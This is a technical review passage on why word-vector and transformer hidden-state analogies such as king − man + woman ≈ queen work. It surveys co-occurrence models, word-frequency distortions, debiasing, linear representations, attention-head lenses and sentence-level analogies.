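Korchinski and colleagues computed co-occurrence tables for 10,000 words from Wikipedia, built word vectors of increasing size from them, and ran the Google analogy questions. Accuracy rose with vector size at first. The log table did better than the raw one, and its accuracy levelled off at high dimensions. These results match the model. In simulations with noise added to the table, accuracy eventually fell again because the later eigenvectors contained mostly noise.

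Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos reported a surprising result in 2020: analogies still work when the training text no longer contains the word pairs that exemplify them, such as man with woman and king with queen. The model explains why. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words and 65,536 entries in the table, and only 256 of those entries, or 0.4%, belong to pairs that differ solely in gender. Deleting them barely changes the main eigenvectors, because all the other columns still record which words tend to appear near male words and which near female words. On the Wikipedia table, Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for each relation's pairs to zero and found a minimal loss of accuracy.

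Setting an entry to zero changes the data less than deleting sentences does. A zero means that king and queen occur together as often as chance predicts, and every other count from the same sentences stays in the table. Deleting the sentences would also remove, for example, some of the evidence that king occurs near throne.

The strength of the accuracy figures as evidence depends on the scoring. The published formula counts an analogy as correct if the right word is the nearest in the whole vocabulary to a* − a + b, by straight-line distance. Neither the formula nor the rest of the paper mentions excluding the question's own words. Taken literally, this is the unrestricted test, which word vectors usually fail. Using distance instead of cosine doesn't make the test easier, because for b* to beat b, the offsets must meet the same condition as with cosines between unit vectors, and with distances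 it applies to vectors of any length. The noise-free model always meets this condition because its offsets are equal, but on Wikipedia it would be demanding. If the program did skip the question's words, as analogy programs commonly do, the curves could partly reflect how close b is to b*. The paper includes no Only-b baseline to settle this.

The model is also more regular than real word vectors. Without noise, its offsets within a relation are exactly parallel, whereas those of real inflections are far from parallel. Korchinski and colleagues say that one complication they leave out is words with several meanings. "Bank," for example, would need two lists of attributes.

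### What the theories predict for transformers

The ratio argument has a direct counterpart at a transformer's last layer. The following derivation uses only the definition of the unembedding. For a prompt with rescaled final hidden state h, the log-probability of the next token x is u(x) · h minus a constant that depends on the prompt, where u(x) is the token's row in the unembedding. Take four prompts that differ only in containing man, king, woman or queen, and suppose that for every next token x

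p(x | king) / p(x | man) = p(x | queen) / p(x | woman)

Then u(x) · [ h(king) − h(man) + h(woman) − h(queen) ] is the same number for every x. If the differences between the rows u(x) span all dimensions, which is normal when the vocabulary is much larger than the dimension of the hidden state, the vector in brackets must be zero, so the four hidden states form an exact parallelogram.

The condition now concerns the model's predictions of what comes next, and it may hold in one sentence and fail in another. The next few tokens could be similar after "Long live the king" and "Long live the queen", but they would differ after "king" and "queen" in a sentence about chess or beekeeping. The derivation also gives no guarantee for earlier layers, because the model does further computation on those hidden states before it produces the probabilities.

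*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the co-occurrence approach to the "is a kind of" relation and checks it on a trained language model. Wyart also co-wrote the attribute model. The paper assumes that how strongly two words co-occur, after allowing for their frequencies, depends only on the number of steps between them in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in hierarchies. It also assumes that this strength is positive and falls with distance. The proofs cover idealised trees in which every branch splits in two, and ignore random variation.

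Under these assumptions, the first dimension of the vectors depends only on a word's level in the tree. The next dimensions separate the broadest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones separate finer divisions, such as birds and fish. Nava and Wyart compared this prediction with vectors built from co-occurrence counts and with the unembedding of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They sampled many 15-word trees, leaving out ambiguous words, and found that both sets of vectors matched the predicted structure substantially better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. Both sets contain one static vector per token, and the study did not test hidden states. Nava and Wyart say that extending the theory to the way transformers train remains a challenge.

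Their theory implies that the relation "is a kind of" should have no common offset. In the idealised version, the dot product of two word vectors is α · exp(−β · distance), and a fit to their tree of organisms gave β = 1.235. With that value, the bird-to-animal and flower-to-plant offsets have a cosine of only about 0.03. The bird-to-animal and fish-to-animal offsets have a cosine of about 0.35, because both end at "animal". Co-occurrence can therefore produce orderly geometry without producing a parallelogram, so a clear hierarchy in a model's vectors doesn't show that adding one vector will move every word up a level.

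Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, dealt with training itself, in a much simplified transformer. It has one attention layer, followed by rescaling and by the addition of the last word's own vector, as in a residual stream. The model sees artificial data, in which each task k has a direction a_k and each word also has a specific part, +b_k or −b_k. All these directions are at right angles to one another. Apart from noise and unrelated concepts, a question word and its answer are

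question = 0.1 a_k ± b_k, answer = a_k ± b_k

so the offset from question to answer is always 0.9 a_k. Bu and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent on question-and-answer sentences teaches the attention layer to output approximately a_k. When the model then receives a prompt of example pairs, it adds this vector to the question word and gives the right answer, with an error rate that can be made as small as desired. Every token in the vocabulary competes, including the question word, so the result doesn't rely on input exclusion.

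When the model was trained on prompts made of example pairs, the attention layer also memorised some of the word-specific parts b_k, and the error rate stayed constant. Simulations with two tasks agreed with the proofs. Error fell to zero for the model trained on question-and-answer sentences but remained at about 0.2 for the model trained on example pairs, even after more than twice as many passes through the data.

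The proof shows how a transformer can learn to use a shared offset, but not why one would arise in language, because every pair in the artificial data has the same offset by construction. Bu and colleagues cite several papers to support the idea that separate concepts have separate linear directions, including *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), by Yibo Jiang and colleagues, which they say offers theoretical and empirical evidence. Their own evidence from a trained language model is a plot of vectors from the 22nd layer of GPT-2 Medium, in which a country's vector plus a task vector lies roughly at the vector for its capital. They limit their claims to recalling facts with single-token answers. They also note that the vector that retrieves capitals in a real model does not exactly match the model's representation of the word "capital", although the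 task and its concept share one direction in their artificial data.

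## How word frequency enters the offsets

Trained vectors differ in length and direction according to how often a word occurs, so an offset between a common word and a rare one can include some of that difference. This is unexpected for vectors that compress a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI) values, because PMI divides out how common each word is. How often the two words of a pair occur together is a separate factor that may determine whether a regular offset forms at all, but it need not distort an offset that has formed.

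### Length and direction

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, worked out how a vector's length should depend on frequency. Skip-gram with negative sampling ideally makes w · c equal to PMI(w, c) − log k, and they applied this to a word and its own context vector. They assumed that every context vector is the word vector multiplied by the same number λ, and that every word has the same probability ρ of turning up in its own context window. Then

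λ |w|² = log ρ − log p(w) − log k

where p(w) is the word's share of the text. Rarer words should therefore have longer vectors. Take one word that occurs 1,000 times per million words and another that occurs 50 times. Their squared lengths differ by log 20, or about 3.0 if λ is 1. The assumption about ρ is only roughly true. In Wikipedia, the share of a word and the rate at which it occurs near itself had a correlation of 0.825, among words that do occur near themselves.

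The sum x + y lies at distance |y| from x and |x| from y, so it is closer to the longer vector. In "the" + "apple", the rarer word "apple" has the longer vector and therefore more influence on the result.

For very rare words the opposite seems to happen. In *FRAGE*, Gong, He and colleagues (2018) studied vectors trained on Google News and called the most frequent 20% of the vocabulary popular and the rest rare. Each vector starts near the origin and moves whenever its word comes up in training. Vectors of popular words moved about twice as far as those of rare words, which were still near the origin at the end. Ethayarajh and colleagues' formula holds for a perfect fit, which a word with only a handful of occurrences never reaches, so the two results probably apply to different parts of the vocabulary.

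Analogy programs usually rescale all vectors to length 1, so the vectors then differ only in direction. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found that the vectors in every set they examined share a large common part. In the Google News set, the average vector has a length of 0.69, while individual vectors have an average length of 2.04. After subtracting the average vector, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Plots of the two strongest directions showed that a word's position along them depends on its frequency. The paper gives no correlation coefficient for this, and the plots don't rule out that the same directions also carry other information.

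Gong and colleagues also found that over 90% of the nearest neighbours of rare words were themselves rare. Neighbours picked at random would be rare 80% of the time, because their definition counts 80% of the vocabulary as rare. Their individual cases are more persuasive. In one, the neighbours of "Peking" included "multicellular", "epigenetic" and "quickest", while "Beijing" ranked 30,938th.

### A frequency direction in the parallelogram

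Suppose one direction in the space records the logarithm of a word's count, and take the following invented counts per million words.

| Word | Count | Logarithm of count |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1,000 | 6.91 |
| woman | 500 | 6.21 |
| king | 200 | 5.30 |
| queen | 50 | 3.91 |

Along this direction, king − man + woman gives 5.30 − 6.91 + 6.21 = 4.61, the logarithm of 100. This corresponds to a word with a count of 200 × 500 / 1,000 = 100, twice that of queen. King is a fifth as common as man, but queen is only a tenth as common as woman, so the two offsets differ even if they match perfectly in meaning.

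The error in predicted frequency does not always change the answer. In the opening section's two-dimensional example, queen was at (2.5, 4) and princess at (3, 3). If the logarithm of the count becomes a third coordinate, and princess has a count of 100, r is (2, 4, 4.61). Its cosine is 0.992 with queen and 0.975 with princess, so queen is still the answer, although princess has exactly the predicted frequency.

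Frequency can also make offsets look more consistent than they are. Suppose that plurals are always a quarter as common as their singulars, with dog at 100, dogs at 25, idea at 400 and ideas at 100. The natural logarithm of the count then falls by 1.39 from singular to plural in both pairs. Suppose also that the vectors encode half of that change, −0.69, along one direction, and that the remaining parts of the two offsets have length 1 and are perpendicular to that direction and to each other. The cosine between the offsets is 0.48 / 1.48, or 0.32, although they share only the drop in frequency. For real inflections, Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.295.

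The shuffled control already includes most of this frequency effect. Wrongly paired offsets still run from singulars to plurals, so they contain the same average drop. For example, the step from dog to ideas is 0 and the step from idea to dogs is −2.77, which again gives an average of −1.39. The wrongly paired inflections had an average cosine of 0.111, which already reflects any frequency gap between the two groups of words, along with every other difference between them. A shared gap therefore cannot easily explain why true pairs did so much better. It could still help them slightly, because the drop varies less when each plural's count follows that of its own singular.

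### Removing the frequency components

If frequency harmed analogies much, removing its effect should help. Mu and Viswanath subtracted the average vector from every word's vector and then deleted the strongest directions, three for the Google News vectors and two for GloVe. The table gives some of their scores before and after. Analogy scores are accuracies on the Google questions, and similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

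| Test | Google News, before | Google News, after | GloVe, before | GloVe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All analogy questions | 72.93 | 73.44 | 76.89 | 77.15 |
| Well-known capitals | 82.01 | 83.60 | 95.06 | 95.96 |
| Currencies | 32.43 | 32.92 | 21.59 | 21.36 |
| Male and female terms | 84.98 | 84.59 | 95.84 | 95.65 |
| Plurals | 91.07 | 90.61 | 95.27 | 95.36 |
| Adjective to adverb | 28.02 | 27.72 | 40.42 | 39.21 |
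| Similarity of rare words | 53.74 | 54.33 | 46.41 | 52.04 |
| Similarity of sentences | 60.88 | 61.45 | 49.19 | 56.76 |

Deleting the directions raised analogy accuracy by half a point or less overall. The largest gain in any category was 1.7 points, for capitals of all countries with the Google News vectors. Accuracy on plurals fell by half a point with one set of vectors and rose by a tenth of a point with the other, so there is no sign that it had depended on a shared frequency gap. In further tests with skip-gram vectors of 300 to 1,000 dimensions, total accuracy changed by between −0.26 and +0.23 points. The deleted directions did matter for other tasks, since the GloVe vectors improved by over five points on rare words and over seven on sentences.

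Mu and Viswanath suggested that the shared parts already cancel when the program subtracts a from a*. The average vector does cancel completely in the offset, although one copy stays in r because b contains it. Frequency cancels only partly. In the invented example, king − man keeps a frequency component of −1.61, which would vanish only if the two words were equally common. The remainder may be too small to change which candidate comes first. Accuracy can't settle this, because the offsets could have become more or less parallel without changing the top candidate.

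Gong and colleagues tried to prevent the problem during training. They added a second network that predicts from a vector whether its word is popular or rare, and trained the vectors both to do their original task and to make this network's predictions less accurate. The correlation between the vectors' similarities and human similarity ratings rose from 52.67 to 58.12 on a rare-word test and by about three points on two others. They also reported gains in language modelling, translation and text classification, but did not test analogies.

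### The gender direction

The most direct evidence that word frequency changes an offset comes from gender pairs. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed Hard Debias, a procedure that finds the main direction of the offsets of ten pairs such as she and he, and removes it from words that should be neutral, such as "doctor". In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether that direction depends on word counts. They trained GloVe on a billion-word corpus, duplicated the sentences containing "boy", and trained it again. The boy–girl offset changed in length by 5.8%, and the man–woman offset by 1.8%. The cosines between the boy–girl offset and the other gender offsets also changed more than the cosines among those other offsets. Duplicating the sentences containing "daughter" produced the same pattern.

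The experiment changes a count while keeping the contexts nearly the same, which makes it better evidence than a correlation. In GloVe's equation, doubling every count in the row for "boy" adds log 2 to each entry, and the constant for "boy" could absorb this without any change to its vector. The offset still moved, probably because GloVe gives more weight to larger counts, which changed the fit to the contexts of "boy". Some of the movement may be variation between training runs, and the 1.8% for man and woman roughly indicates the size of that variation. Wang and colleagues changed only two words, and the offset's length and direction remained recognizable in both cases.

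Wang and colleagues removed one strong direction from the vectors before applying Hard Debias. To measure the remaining bias, they took the words that had leaned most strongly male or female and tested how accurately a clustering program could separate the two groups, where 50% is chance. For the top 500 words, the extra step lowered clustering accuracy from 62.1% with Hard Debias alone to 55.5% for GloVe, and from 74.3% to 52.3% for word2vec. Accuracy on the Google analogies was 70.8% for the original GloVe vectors and 70.4% after both steps. Wang and colleagues chose the direction whose removal lowered clustering accuracy most, which was the second strongest for GloVe and the eighth strongest for word2vec. They relied on Mu and Viswanath for the idea that this direction represents frequency, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that frequency was the cause.

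Researchers often score a word's gender bias by comparing its similarity to female words with its similarity to male words, which amounts to measuring its position along a gender offset. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023) found that skip-gram and GloVe tend to give frequent words a male bias, and that GloVe tends to give rare words a female one. They then randomly shuffled the words of the corpus, which destroys every real association but keeps each word's count. The pattern remained, so it must come from the way the score works. A score computed directly from PMI did not clearly depend on frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout.

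These results only partly support the claim that frequency drives offsets. Frequency measurably distorts the gender direction, and bias scores based on such a direction can show a bias that the text does not contain. For capitals, plurals, verb forms and the other analogy categories, the only test in these studies was removing strong components, which left accuracy almost unchanged. None of the experiments shows that frequency produces most of the parallelism in any relation.

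### Frequency inside a transformer

In a transformer, a word's hidden states form a cloud of points, and the word's frequency affects this cloud too. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) reports that words that were rare in the training data have less varied clouds and are easier to identify from their vectors. These differences distort measures of similarity between words, and the paper finds that the distortions disproportionately affect under-represented populations, such as those of South America and Africa. A vector built from country names could therefore behave differently for Paraguay and France because of how often each name appears in the training data, regardless of the relation the vector is meant to represent.

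The rows of the unembedding can also encode token frequency. *Frequency-Aware Contrastive Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) plotted these rows for a translation transformer and found that tokens of different frequency lie in different regions, with rare tokens occupying a narrower space.

In activation arithmetic at the last layer, adding a vector v to the hidden state changes the score of token x by u(x) · v. Suppose the component of u(x) along one direction is the logarithm of x's count, as in the example above, and v has a component of −0.5 along that direction. The score of "queen" then rises by 0.5 × log 20, or about 1.5, relative to that of "man". This multiplies the odds of "queen" over "man" by about 4.5, even if the rest of v has no effect. A vector that points towards rarer tokens can therefore seem to work when the right answers are rarer than the tokens they replace.

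Averaging over many example pairs removes only some frequency differences. Differences like the one between king and queen vary in direction from pair to pair and largely cancel, but a difference that all the pairs share, such as plurals being rarer than singulars, remains in full. The same applies to vectors for behaviours if the prompts that show a behaviour consistently use rarer words than the prompts they are matched with. Pairing the items wrongly, as in the control used by Fournier and colleagues, leaves the averaged vector exactly the same, because the average difference doesn't depend on which item goes with which. An averaged vector therefore can't be used to tell a relation between pairs from a difference between two groups of words, including a difference in frequency. Telling them apart requires a test on individual pairs.

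### Whether a pair must occur together often

Ethayarajh and colleagues linked offsets to co-occurrence through a quantity they called co-occurrence shifted PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) = log [ p(x | y) · p(y | x) ]

Under the assumptions behind the length formula, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as their csPMI rises. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have the same length, so all pairs in a relation must have the same csPMI. The two sides that join words from different pairs must also have equal csPMI, and the four word vectors must lie in one plane. With the invented counts above, if man and woman make up 20 of every million word pairs, king and queen must make up about 2.8. In trained vectors, csPMI and distance were moderately correlated, with a correlation of 0.50.

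They compared the Google categories on Wikipedia, with the 100,000 most frequent words as candidates. The table shows some of the results. Its middle columns give the median number of times the two words in a pair occurred together and the variance of csPMI across the pairs.

| Category | Median co-occurrences | Variance of csPMI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and state | 4,483 | 2.98 | 74.4% |
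| Well-known capitals | 3,436.5 | 0.35 | 95.4% |
| Past tense | 444 | 1.02 | 65.1% |
| Plurals | 342.5 | 0.59 | 87.7% |
| Comparatives | 194.5 | 1.16 | 87.2% |
| Adjective to adverb | 46 | 1.99 | 50.0% |
| Currencies | 19 | 4.01 | 9.2% |

Accuracy fell as the variance in csPMI rose, with a correlation of −0.70. Across all 14 categories, accuracy also had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the median co-occurrence count, or 0.68 without currencies. Ethayarajh and colleagues explain this by noise, which they found to be smaller for word pairs that occur together more often. A few sentences can shift csPMI considerably for a pair seen together 19 times.

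The table doesn't show that the two words of a pair need to occur together, because words that rarely occur together are often rare words, whose vectors are noisy for other reasons. For static vectors, analogies survive even when the pairs themselves are deleted, a result that Korchinski and colleagues explain. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, since deletion changes the co-occurrences and leaves the rest of the text in place.

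Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined the same question in transformers. They used 24 factual relations, such as countries and their largest cities, and dropped one, landmarks and their continents, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica. For each relation they fitted a linear map, which is more flexible than an offset because it multiplies the subject's hidden state by a matrix before adding a vector. Their main measure, causality, is how often an edit based on this map makes the model give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. They counted a co-occurrence whenever subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, which is much longer than skip-gram's ten-word window. The table shows roughly how many co-occurrences a relation needed,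 on average, before causality was consistently above 0.9.

| Model | Training text | Average co-occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Dolma | 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | the Pile | 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | Dolma | 4,000 |

The smallest model needed the most exposure, although three models are too few to establish a trend. Merullo and colleagues also tested versions of the OLMo models saved at eight points during training, after 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. A relation that had passed the threshold early in training usually had a good linear map already, so the number of co-occurrences seemed to matter more than the stage of training. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence, 0.66 with subject frequency and 0.59 with object frequency, so word frequency alone is less likely to explain the result. For eight commonsense relations, such as fruits and their outside colours,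 the correlation with co-occurrence was only 0.42, and Merullo and colleagues warn that co-occurrence is a poorer measure of how often such relations appear in text.

The reverse inference, from the quality of the linear maps to how often terms occurred in the training text, works less well. A program trained to make these estimates on one model was tested on another. For objects in GPT-J's training data, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when it used the model's answer probabilities instead and 31% for always guessing the average. For co-occurrences in OLMo's data, the figure was 68% using the maps and 67% for always guessing the average. The estimates could also depend heavily on the example used. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's data, and the program estimated 5,826 from the Prince William example but 131 from the Prince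 Harry one.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the thresholds are necessary. The abstract says that linear maps form consistently "but not exclusively" above them, but the conclusion says that relations below them will not have a linear map. The abstract's weaker claim fits better with a correlation of 0.82, which leaves room for exceptions. According to Merullo and colleagues, *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* also gives a theoretical reason for exceptions, which is that gradient descent favours linear representations even when the frequencies do not meet the condition that would guarantee them.

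A model can also complete a relation accurately without having a good linear map for it. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when its prompt included five examples, but the linear map's causality score was only 44%, and stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim about these results, because testing one would have required retraining models on altered text, which was too expensive. Their study therefore has no equivalent of the experiment on static vectors that isolated the effect of co-occurrence by deleting the pairs and retraining.

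## Parallelogram tests on transformer hidden states

A transformer's hidden state for "king" changes with the sentence and the layer, so anyone who repeats the 2013 analogy test on a language model first has to choose a sentence, a layer and a measure of closeness.

### One word, many vectors

Researchers met this problem around 2019 with BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (a recurrent network), the first widely used models to give a word different hidden states in different contexts. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that a single static vector explained on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states, in every layer of all three models. Two hidden states of the same word still had a higher cosine similarity than hidden states of two different words, but this same-word similarity was much lower in the upper layers.

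One way around the problem is to use the model's static token vectors, in which Fournier and colleagues found consistent offsets for BERT's inflections. However, 3CosAdd's accuracy on inflections fell from 56.8% to 1.8% when the question's own words were allowed as answers. Accuracy on derivations such as life : lifeless fell much less, from 28.8% to 22.9% for BERT and from 35.9% to 24.8% for GPT-2. None of the four sets of ordinary word vectors in the same comparison got above 3% on derivations under those conditions. BERT and GPT-2 may do better because they split rarer words into pieces, so words with the same ending may share part of their vectors.

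Another way is to give the model a single word and take its final hidden state, as Mahajan and colleagues did. A second experiment of theirs suggests that this is a poor substitute for the word's hidden state in a sentence. They put 1,200 words into sentences and measured the angle between each word's hidden state there and its hidden state alone. In one set of sentences, the average angle was 82 degrees for LLaMA2 and between 59 and 69 degrees for four other open models. Replacing an earlier word with a synonym turned the original word's hidden state by only 10 to 17 degrees, and using the original word in a different sense turned it by 51 to 64 degrees. Putting a word in a sentence therefore changes its hidden state about as much as changing its sense does, and much more in LLaMA2.

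An earlier version of the study by Mahajan and colleagues includes a table that splits the BATS scores by type of relation. The table compares LLaMA2 with ada-002, an OpenAI model built to turn each text into a single vector for comparison. The baseline is their SimilarToB rule, which uses only one of the question's words.

| Relation group | LLaMA2, 3CosAdd | LLaMA2, baseline | ada-002, 3CosAdd | ada-002, baseline |
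|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 23.0% | 13.0% | 76.1% | 27.6% |
| Derivation | 27.1% | 11.8% | 67.7% | 13.4% |
| Encyclopedic | 5.5% | 5.4% | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| Dictionary | 2.3% | 2.6% | 9.7% | 9.0% |

Vector arithmetic on LLaMA2 did no better than the baseline on the last two groups. The ada-002 vectors had a large lead on grammar and almost none on dictionary relations. Finley and colleagues found much the same pattern for static vectors.

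### Angles that the model leaves open

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), Park, Choe and Veitch tested whether differences between rows of the unembedding matrix, such as u(queen) − u(king), share a direction when the word pairs differ in the same concept. They also argued that there is no particular reason to think ordinary cosine similarity is the right way to compare directions.

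A short calculation shows why. Take any invertible matrix M, multiply every last-layer hidden state by M, and multiply every row by the inverse transpose of M. A token's score, u · h, becomes

(M⁻ᵀu) · (Mh) = uᵀM⁻¹Mh = u · h

This change leaves the model's predictions the same, but it can completely change the angles between hidden states and between rows. The same algebra applies to the word and context vectors of skip-gram. Multiplying by M keeps a parallelogram a parallelogram, because M acts on all four corners alike. But whether an imperfect parallelogram counts as close, and which word is nearest to the computed point, depends on M.

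Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a causal inner product, a replacement for the dot product in which concepts that can vary independently of each other are at right angles. A text's language and the gender of the person it mentions would be two such concepts. Their practical version is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ C⁻¹ v

where C is the covariance matrix of the rows across the vocabulary. Multiplying all rows by M⁻ᵀ changes C in a way that exactly compensates, so this product stays the same whichever M one picks. It also reduces the influence of the directions in which the rows vary most.

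That second property matters because a few directions often dominate. Ethayarajh found that hidden states were spread unevenly over directions in every layer of the three models. In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel traced the effect on cosine to a few coordinates, often only one to three, in models such as BERT and GPT-2. These coordinates were largely different from those that mattered to the models' behaviour. Newer models have the general symptom too. Mahajan and colleagues found that random word pairs had higher cosines in LLaMA, OpenELM and ada-002 than in word2vec or GloVe.

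A large coordinate that is the same for every word does not change the ranking of candidates in an analogy question, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's score. It does raise the cosines between unrelated words. Suppose the coordinate is always 20 and the rest of each hidden state has length 10. Two unrelated words whose other coordinates are at right angles then have a cosine of 400/500, or 0.8. This fits the results for ada-002, which had high cosines between random words and yet the best 3CosAdd score of the 13 models, 41.2%.

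The large coordinate causes problems when it varies from word to word for reasons unrelated to the relation. Suppose that, without that coordinate, two offsets each have length 1 and their cosine is 0.6. The next table shows their cosine with the coordinate included.

| Change in the large coordinate | Offsets with cosine 0.6 elsewhere | Offsets with cosine 0 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| +2 in both pairs | 0.92 | 0.80 |
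| +2 in one, −2 in the other | −0.68 | −0.80 |

The single coordinate determines whether the offsets look parallel or opposed. To correct this, Timkey and van Schijndel standardised the hidden states, subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate counts for more than another. The covariance matrix in the causal inner product has the same effect on offsets if the coordinates are uncorrelated.

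### Arithmetic through eighty attention heads

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, ran the Google analogies on hidden states of Llama-2-7b and found a different way to filter those states. They suspected that information about a word's meaning and information about its spelling interfere with each other. The hidden state for "boat" encodes that a boat floats, but also that the word is lowercase, starts with b and looks like "coat". A search for words with related meanings should ignore spelling, and vice versa.

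Feucht and colleagues built their filter from the model's own attention heads. A head compresses a hidden state x with a matrix V and maps the result back with a matrix O, so the head passes on OVx. In earlier work, they had identified two kinds of head that the model uses to copy earlier text. Concept induction heads copy a word's meaning, and token induction heads copy the exact tokens. They added up the OV matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads to get one matrix, the concept lens, and did the same with 80 token heads to get the token lens. The heads come from different layers, so each sum does not correspond to any single step the model performs.

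The test itself had four steps:

1. Put the same phrase before every word in a task. For capitals it was "She travelled to", for currencies "You will have to pay in", and for family terms "Did you talk to her".
2. Run the model on each phrase separately and save the hidden state at the word's last token, at a chosen layer.
3. Multiply each saved state by the concept lens, the token lens, the sum of all heads' matrices, or nothing at all.
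4. Compute a* − a + b, for example Athens − Greece + China, and check whether the nearest word is Beijing.

Feucht and colleagues report nearest-neighbour accuracy of 80% with the transformation and 47% with raw hidden states. For capitals, the arithmetic was as accurate as Llama-2-7b with five worked examples in its prompt.

Multiplying by a matrix L replaces the dot product x · y with xᵀ(LᵀL)y, so the lens is another choice of inner product, taken from attention weights instead of a covariance matrix. A made-up example shows how this can make an analogy succeed. Suppose the two offsets share a component of length 1, and each also has its own component of length 1.5, at right angles to everything else. The cosine between the offsets is 1/3.25, or 0.31. Under the 60-degree condition for offsets of equal length, b* outranks b only if the cosine is above 0.5, so the analogy fails. If L halves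 only the components that the offsets do not share, the cosine rises to 1/1.56, or 0.64, and b* outranks b. The choice of heads came from the earlier work on copying, so the lens was not fitted to the analogy questions.

One feature of the scoring makes the test harder and another makes it easier. Wrong answers were often words from the question, so the search evidently did not exclude them. An Only-b baseline would score zero in such a test, because b is always its own nearest neighbour. Closeness to b is therefore not enough to make b* the answer. But the only candidates were the words in the same task. The currency task covers 30 countries, which gives at most 60 candidates. The candidates in the capitals task are countries and capitals, so the search for China's capital cannot return Shanghai, the kind of neighbour that misled the word vectors in the Baghdad example.

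The pattern across tasks mostly fits the division between meaning and spelling:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Capitals, family terms | The concept lens worked best |
| code : coding | The token lens worked best, but less well than arithmetic did for capitals |
| cow : cows | Both lenses worked |
| search : searches | Only the token lens worked |
| Adverbs, comparatives, superlatives | The lenses had no advantage over the sum of all heads |
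| likely : unlikely | Poor, as expected for a symmetric relation |

Feucht and colleagues found it odd that -ing forms, which seem simpler, were harder than capitals. They suggest that verbs with -s need the token lens because that ending mainly marks agreement with the subject and adds no meaning to the verb.

Feucht and colleagues also tried tasks from later research on language models, and many failed. Some were many-to-one, such as finding a word's first letter, and others may be too complex, such as matching national parks to states. They describe the first-letter task as a success for the token lens in their introduction and as an expected failure in their appendix. Both can be true if the lens improves on raw hidden states but accuracy is still low.

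Accuracy also depended on the introductory phrase. When the model was given each word alone, accuracy on currencies was much lower, possibly because a word such as "real" is not recognisable as money without context. Accuracy on common capitals and nationality adjectives was slightly higher without a phrase.

The lenses are less selective than the word "subspace" suggests, because each head's matrix can only pass on a limited number of dimensions but the sum of 80 of them covers all 4,096. To see how many are needed, Feucht and colleagues kept only the strongest directions of each lens. Accuracy held up with as few as 256. They ran this check at the layer where each task had already done best, which is reasonable for testing the effect of removing directions, but any accuracy quoted from it would overstate performance.

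### Whole sentences

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy tested analogies between sentences instead of single words, using three models released in 2025 or shortly before (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B). Every sentence had the form "the actor will see the chef," and its vector was the last layer's hidden state at the full stop. Combining 77 occupations with five verbs gave 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 sentences. Citing Linzen's criticism, Zhang and McCoy kept all of them as candidate answers, including the ones in the question.

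A typical question takes the offset from "the doctor will help the student" to "the lawyer will help the student" and adds it to "the doctor will see the chef". The correct answer is "the lawyer will see the chef". Each of the 44,468 questions changed either the subject or the object. Every sentence has 76 neighbours that differ from it only in the subject, which makes the correct answer harder to pick out.

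The paper's most striking accuracy, 99.2%, comes from small recurrent networks, not transformers. Zhang and McCoy trained these networks to copy or reverse six-number sequences, and the analogies swapped up to three of the numbers. The candidate answers were only the sequences that appeared in the test questions.

For all the models, they then asked why the parallelogram should hold. Their answer uses tensor product representations, which Paul Smolensky proposed around 1990 as a way to store structured information in a vector. Each item, or filler, has a vector f, and each position, or role, has a vector r. To bind a filler to its role, one multiplies every entry of f by every entry of r, which gives a table of numbers written f ⊗ r. The hidden state is then

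h = W · ( f_doctor ⊗ r_subject + f_see ⊗ r_verb + f_chef ⊗ r_object ) + constant

where W is a matrix that turns the summed table into a vector of the right size. Replacing the doctor with a lawyer changes the hidden state by

W · ( (f_lawyer − f_doctor) ⊗ r_subject )

The verb, the object and the constant have cancelled. The offset is therefore the same in every sentence, and the parallelogram is exact.

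Zhang and McCoy fitted f, r and W to each model's hidden states. The fit explained 64% to 74% of the variance in the three language models and at least 90% in three embedding models. They suggest that the language models fit less well because their hidden state at the full stop was not trained to summarise a sentence. Offsets calculated from the fitted formula solved the analogies at least as accurately as offsets measured on the real models, and needed one run of the model per question instead of three. In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, the measured offsets for the same change of subject had an average cosine of 0.89, which corresponds to an angle of about 27 degrees. The average angle between offsets for real inflections in the Google News vectors was 73 degrees.

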